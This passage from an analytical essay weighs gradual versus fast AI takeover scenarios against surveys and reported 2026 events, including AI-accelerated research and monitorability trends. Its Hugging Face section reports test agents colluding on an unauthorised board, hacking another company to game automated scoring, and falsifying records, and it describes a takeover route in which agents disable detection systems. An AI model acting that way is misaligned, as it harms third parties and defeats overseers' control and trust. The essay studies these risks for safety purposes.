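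Telling a story three ways makes the concept clear, but it isn't evidence that real competition is as strong as it is in the story. One reader objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can resist automation.

### Would alignment stop it?

Critch concluded that an extra researcher would do more good working on bargaining and institutions than on aligning single systems, though he wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to change jobs. He reasoned that technology companies were already trying hard to make their systems behave as intended, while few people worried about extinction were studying how competitors could reach agreements. He recommended research on how several learning systems interact, on fairness and transparency, and on combining the preferences of many people.

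In the comments, Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy answered that the companies' systems are simply misaligned. Christiano argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. He said an aligned company could automate completely, trade in the same network and still hand its profits to shareholders when they asked, and its AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. Kosoy added that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better.

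Carl Shulman applied the argument to governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over $54 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in annual output. Such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than preventing extinction. He thought honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including them, and that the leaders would then act out of self-preservation, as they have done to avoid nuclear war. He allowed that this could change if AI let small countries and companies match the superpowers.

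Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch also warned against treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned", because 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, whereas 0.9999 becomes practically zero. This difference matters if a single bad decision can be fatal, but much less if people can find and repair mistakes.

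Christiano saw a textbook case of misalignment in a system that keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. To that extent the two were arguing about a word, but they also disagreed about how competition works. Critch thought the production-minded parts of rival countries would cooperate with each other better than the countries themselves do, and so overwhelm them. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that shared its methods with Chinese competitors for free would do worse than one that charged for them, so he didn't see why competition would favour sharing. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But human-run companies can make the same bargain, and it doesn't explain why their owners would lose control.

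Another reader described a case in which alignment might not help. Leaders hand military decisions to loyal AI systems that are bad at bargaining, and those systems, acting in good faith, make hair-trigger threats that lead to war. Shulman thought it unlikely that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, or that AI powerful enough for the job would forecast the danger so poorly.

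Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction this century through a multipolar race, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at no more than about 3 per cent. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment of individual AI systems would remove most of the risk in either case, though he accepted that America and China might knowingly gamble with the world even with aligned advisers.

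Rohin Shah argued that the Production Web story requires failures of both alignment and coordination, so making either failure much less severe would make the story much less likely. He guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good working on alignment, but thought that which subject interested them mattered more. Critch agreed that personal interest mattered more.

### What serving people costs

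Much of the dispute is about how much influence a company or country loses by continuing to look after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. In his example, the average actor saves 99 per cent of its resources, while one actor saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on things it values. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, the actor that saves less has lost about half its share of the world.

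How far the lower saver's share falls depends on how growth works. Suppose each actor's resources double every period, and it then saves 99% or 95% of them. The economy grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per period, so it takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold. The lower saver's share is multiplied by about 0.95/0.99 each period, so it falls to about 0.57 of its starting value. If instead growth is continuous and proportional to the savings rate, the lower saver's resources grow by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and its share falls only to about 0.69 of its starting value.

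Both results support Christiano, but the first depends on fast growth between rounds of spending. If resources grew by 10 per cent each period instead of doubling, the same savings rates would apply for about 108 periods, and the share would fall to roughly 1 per cent of its starting value.

The example also assumes that everyone earns the same return on what they save. Critch's cautious boards lose ground because they are slower, and the effect of a permanently lower growth rate compounds, unlike the one-time loss of influence from a single delay. If meetings with humans halved a company's growth rate, the company would grow 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share would fall to 1 per cent of where it began.

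Property rights also have to hold. Christiano noted that taxes typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than this effect does, and that seizure in war would matter even more. Nothing in the example helps people who own little and live on their wages.

### Why institutions have served people

People without capital have influence largely because others need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need explains much of why economies, states and cultures have served human interests. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. States have needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of these could refuse.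 Cultures have needed living people to pass them on, so those that destroyed their followers tended to disappear.

If AI replaces people in all these roles, people may keep their votes and their right to boycott a product, but they lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. A state in this position is comparable to a "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on the consent of taxpayers. An automated state could depend on its people even less, because it could also replace the human police that a dictator with oil still needs.

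In the milder version of the story, people grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In the worse version, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution could correct a failing one, because power in one area can serve harmful ends in another as easily as good ones. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also weaken people's means of correcting institutions. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, they come to depend on it just as it stops needing their taxes. The incentives to replace people also operate everywhere at once, since companies want to cut costs, governments fear falling behind their rivals, and some people want AI companions.

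"Gradual Disempowerment" first proposes measuring AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular culture created by humans. It also proposes compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. The paper expects these restrictions and taxes to be stopgaps, because countries that give up the economic gains may fall behind countries that don't. For the longer term, it suggests faster democratic procedures, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a society of people and machines responsive to human values. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. It also quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result,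 which is far above his earlier estimate.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes up the tax proposal and argues that governments must act before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The point about timing is sound, but a state funded by AI taxes would have the kind of income that makes citizens dispensable. The paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, which is closer to the milder version of disempowerment.

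### Would people with aligned AI stay in control?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised much the same objection to gradual disempowerment that Christiano and Kosoy had raised to the Production Web. He argued that if AI systems are loyal and capable, people can ask them whether a proposed arrangement would cause them to lose power. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, so they would reject such arrangements, and they wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals to do so. Greenblatt also estimated that feeding everyone costs around 1 per cent of world output, so keeping people alive wouldn't be much of a burden. He accepted that power might end up in very few hands and that many people might die in conflicts along the way.

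One of the paper's authors called this a good objection that the paper hadn't directly addressed. He replied that competition works on so many levels that races to the bottom would remain hard to avoid, and that the main question was how much it would take to coordinate. In a later exchange, Greenblatt suggested that the disagreement was about whether keeping AI loyal sets a company back once or perpetually. How far a cautious company's share falls depends on this same difference between a single delay and a lower growth rate.

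Kulveit gives a different answer in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He argues that asking a loyal superintelligence for help assumes it is loyal to you, but a powerful company or government will probably have built it, and weaker AI will already have changed what that institution wants and how much it needs people. He also criticizes a "shell game" in which people expect the state to repair the economy, culture to restrain the state, and the economy or the state to repair culture.

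This is a plausible argument that most people would lose influence even if alignment succeeded technically, but a less convincing one that everyone would. Another reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI. The paper has no step-by-step account of how this would happen. It does cite England's landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. That shows that owning capital may not be enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. But the entrepreneurs were human, so the example fits a transfer of power between people better than one from people to machines.

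Kulveit concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first. He adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely, so a slow loss of human influence across many institutions could still end with one group or system in charge.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use.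 Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently across regions, shaped by Europe's labour protections and China's political controls.

He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Slow technical change could therefore produce abrupt political conflict, for instance between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

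This is a good reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly from full to none, but a weaker reason to expect a better ending. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and policing could stop a revolt before it became effective. Whether resistance works may therefore depend on timing, since a strike is powerful while employers still need the strikers, and a mutiny is possible only while armies consist of people.

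### Attempts to measure disempowerment

The most direct evidence so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The team, which included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word, and a few later regretted it.

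In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, though a change in who gives feedback might explain it. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train on such ratings may reward the behaviour, much as in Christiano's story of systems that pursue measurable approval. This also weakens the hope that people will use honest AI advisers to protect their own influence, since some may prefer an adviser that flatters them.

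Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations, and say the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and structural. They suggest one link between the two. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone. If those teams' output didn't reflect human values, important work could drift away from those values before AI replaced anyone.

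Evidence about whole economies is more indirect. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports accelerating AI adoption, large and concentrated investment, and labour projections that suggest people will change jobs more than work will disappear. These figures track how far AI has spread, and people could use a great deal of AI while still deciding what it is for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but offers it as conceptual shorthand without measurements. A low score wouldn't by itself show permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to recover their influence. A single number also wouldn't show whether billions of people held that influence or only a handful, and the arguments of Greenblatt and *Gradual Disempowerment* most need evidence on that question.

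## What surveys and events to December 2026 show

### What researchers expect

Neither story has a clear lead in surveys of researchers. For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been responsible. The scenarios were a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, the two scenarios in Christiano's 2019 essay, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent.

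Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system. Some may have come to doubt Yudkowsky's story, but Clarke and colleagues point out that others may only have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years, and giving probability to each new one leaves less for the old one. On average, respondents gave about 16 per cent to the single system and 34 per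 cent to Christiano's two parts together. The survey's description of Part II mentions several AIs but no speed, so these figures are better evidence about how many systems researchers expected to be involved than about how fast they expected a catastrophe to unfold.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk asked attendees where the field should put more resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into it, and those who expected this later leaned towards less. Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it.

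The survey had no question on whether failure would be slow or fast, and its other answers can't show what respondents think about that. A person can expect advanced AI soon without expecting a fast takeoff once it arrives. Someone who thinks misalignment is the greatest risk might also prefer to put extra money elsewhere, if they think work on it is already the best funded.

Critics also objected to the guest list. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, circulated memos promoting work on human takeover, and then polled them. Another thought the list under-represented several groups, including MIRI and campaigners for a pause. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, answers from volunteers on one invitation list are weak evidence about the wider field. Neither Yudkowsky's story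 nor Christiano's covers the respondents' main worry, which is that AI that does what its owners want could give those owners a decisive strategic advantage.

### AI is speeding up AI research

Measurements of AI research bear more directly on the dispute over speed. Christiano expected AI to take over that research gradually, while Yudkowsky doubted that AI would do all of it before the world ended.

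In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main calculation, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

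The estimate has other weaknesses. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

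Faster progress can also have causes other than AI doing research. In April the research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration by comparing how well different curves, fitted to past results, predicted later ones. The resulting paper, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were a new technique, and new techniques also sped up AI progress when people did all the research.

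METR has measured roughly one doubling in the pace of AI progress, which could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time speedup. In an explosion, the pace might double after a year, again after six months, again after three, and so on. Any number of doublings would then fit into two years, and only some outside limit would stop the process. If the pace instead doubles once and stays there, the next two years bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is fast but manageable by comparison. Which of these happens depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make up for the remaining problems being harder.

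METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes the trend continues through the parts of research that AI still does badly.

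OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how uneven those parts are. In October, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models, and OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

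The work still done by people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Real research would run into other limits, such as the supply of chips for experiments, but the arithmetic shows how a steady rise in automation could produce modest acceleration for years and then a great deal at the end. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German-language article by ai-monitor, cites Anthropic as reporting that AI leads 26 per cent of the company's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

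So far this is closer to what Christiano predicted. AI does part of the research, the pace has risen, and people can still measure it. Yudkowsky's story also allows a gradual beginning, since his chain reaction takes off only above a threshold. One point in his favour is that research inside the laboratories is already accelerating, while world output is growing far more slowly than the 19 per cent a year, or doubling in four years, that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. That four-year doubling could still come first, but it would have to start soon if Mowshowitz's extrapolation is even roughly right.

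People may also learn of each step late. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research almost four months before the review came out.

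### Can one developer pull ahead?

Faster research could also concentrate power, even in a slow takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that the value of a technological lead depends on how fast technology is changing. A company one year ahead today has somewhat better products. If AI compressed a hundred ordinary years of research into one, a one-year lead would be like the gap between a modern army and one from the 1920s, and might be a decisive strategic advantage.

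But if rivals also move a hundred times as fast, keeping a one-year lead becomes as hard as keeping a hundred-year lead would be now. Kokotajlo addressed this difficulty in a follow-up. The leader gains only if its research speeds up more than the leaks, publications and job changes through which others learn what it knows. Nobody knows how large a decisive advantage would have to be.

METR found progress at 1.4 times the old pace when it included models from all developers, against 1.9 times for Anthropic alone, which could be a sign that Anthropic is pulling ahead. If that difference were real and lasted, Anthropic would gain about half a year of old-pace progress on the field every year, which is how Kokotajlo's story might begin. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case it has sped up less than the figures suggest,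 or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Developers behind the leaders seem to be keeping up, though perhaps not gaining. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But if the whole field now moves at 1.4 times its old pace, four to seven months contain about as much progress as six to ten did before. The comparison is rough, since it applies a general measure of progress to one skill, but it illustrates Kokotajlo's point that a shorter lead can be worth just as much.

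That comparison covers only public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could reflect a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. A company that was pulling ahead and wanted to use its lead would have good reason not to release its best model, so a narrow gap between public models doesn't rule out a large private lead.

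Christiano's stories assume close competition. Yudkowsky's story is also compatible with it, because a takeoff lasting days could begin in one of two equally advanced laboratories and end before the other caught up. A few leading AI companies are far from the crowded economy of Critch's Production Web.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had been set impossible tasks by mistake. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could make cheating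 look legitimate.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. More than 90 per cent of those active on the board during the attack joined in quickly, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

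Christiano's story fits this better than Yudkowsky's. The agents broke into another company's computers to get a good score, much like the server takeover in Christiano's list of ways to corrupt a measurement. Yudkowsky also expects AI to acquire whatever access helps with its goal, but the AI he fears most would have waited until it could win. These agents left 70,000 messages and files for investigators to find, though their clumsiness is weak evidence about how a more capable system would behave.

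The attack also shows how hard it is to say whether one system or many caused a failure. According to Greenblatt, an unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the activity, and a second model accounted for only about 5 per cent. Hundreds of agents were colluding, but most were copies of the same model. Yudkowsky's argument that competing AIs would combine against humans assumed superintelligences that could verify each other's promises. These agents were much weaker and cooperated anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Their cooperation is a strong reason not to rely on copies of a model to guard one another, but it is weaker evidence about whether rival companies' models would collude.

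Christiano had warned that people might get no medium-sized warning shots if they were good at stopping small failures, but they have now had one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot and reported that researchers think better security alone wouldn't prevent a repeat. Christiano's more specific worry is about what happens next. He thought AI might learn from being caught to misbehave only when it can't be caught.

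Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks this could be the last clear warning. She describes a possible route to takeover in which agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it, and bring newer models into it as the company hands over more of its work. By the time anyone resists, governments and armies depend on those models. The route starts inside one company, as Yudkowsky's story does, but it involves many agents and needs the widespread dependence that Christiano describes.

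### What people did with the warning

OpenAI gave the outside investigators access and published its own findings. It says it is strengthening security, monitoring and alignment, and that new safeguards are guiding the pace of its development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist went further in September, calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace that month. METR's finding that Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed came out eight weeks later.

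Platformer reported a debate over whether the findings should push lawmakers to create ways of pacing AI development. Governments took more limited action. The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident, in which agents under test acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most testing after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), later wrote to the prime minister about their concerns over AI. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

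None of these government actions limits how fast companies improve their models. Four months is a short time for legislation, so it is too early to say that the warning has failed. But the pattern so far resembles Christiano's 2021 story, in which people fix each failure and carry on because they fear falling behind. It also fits the view of Yudkowsky, who never expected much from political action.

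### Oversight is getting harder

Developers commonly have one AI monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated in May.

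The volume of transcripts itself makes oversight difficult. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for the Hugging Face investigation, says there is no good way to oversee "swarms" of agents. He could make sense of the more than a thousand extremely long transcripts only by using AI tools, which were about as capable as the agents they were analysing. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform.

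Christiano and Yudkowsky both predicted that oversight would get harder. Christiano expected systems to become too complicated for people to inspect, and Yudkowsky expected AI to conceal its goals. The institute's results don't show that any model is hiding a bad goal, because a model with good goals could become just as hard to monitor. But the harder a model is to monitor, the less its developers can learn about whether its goals are good.
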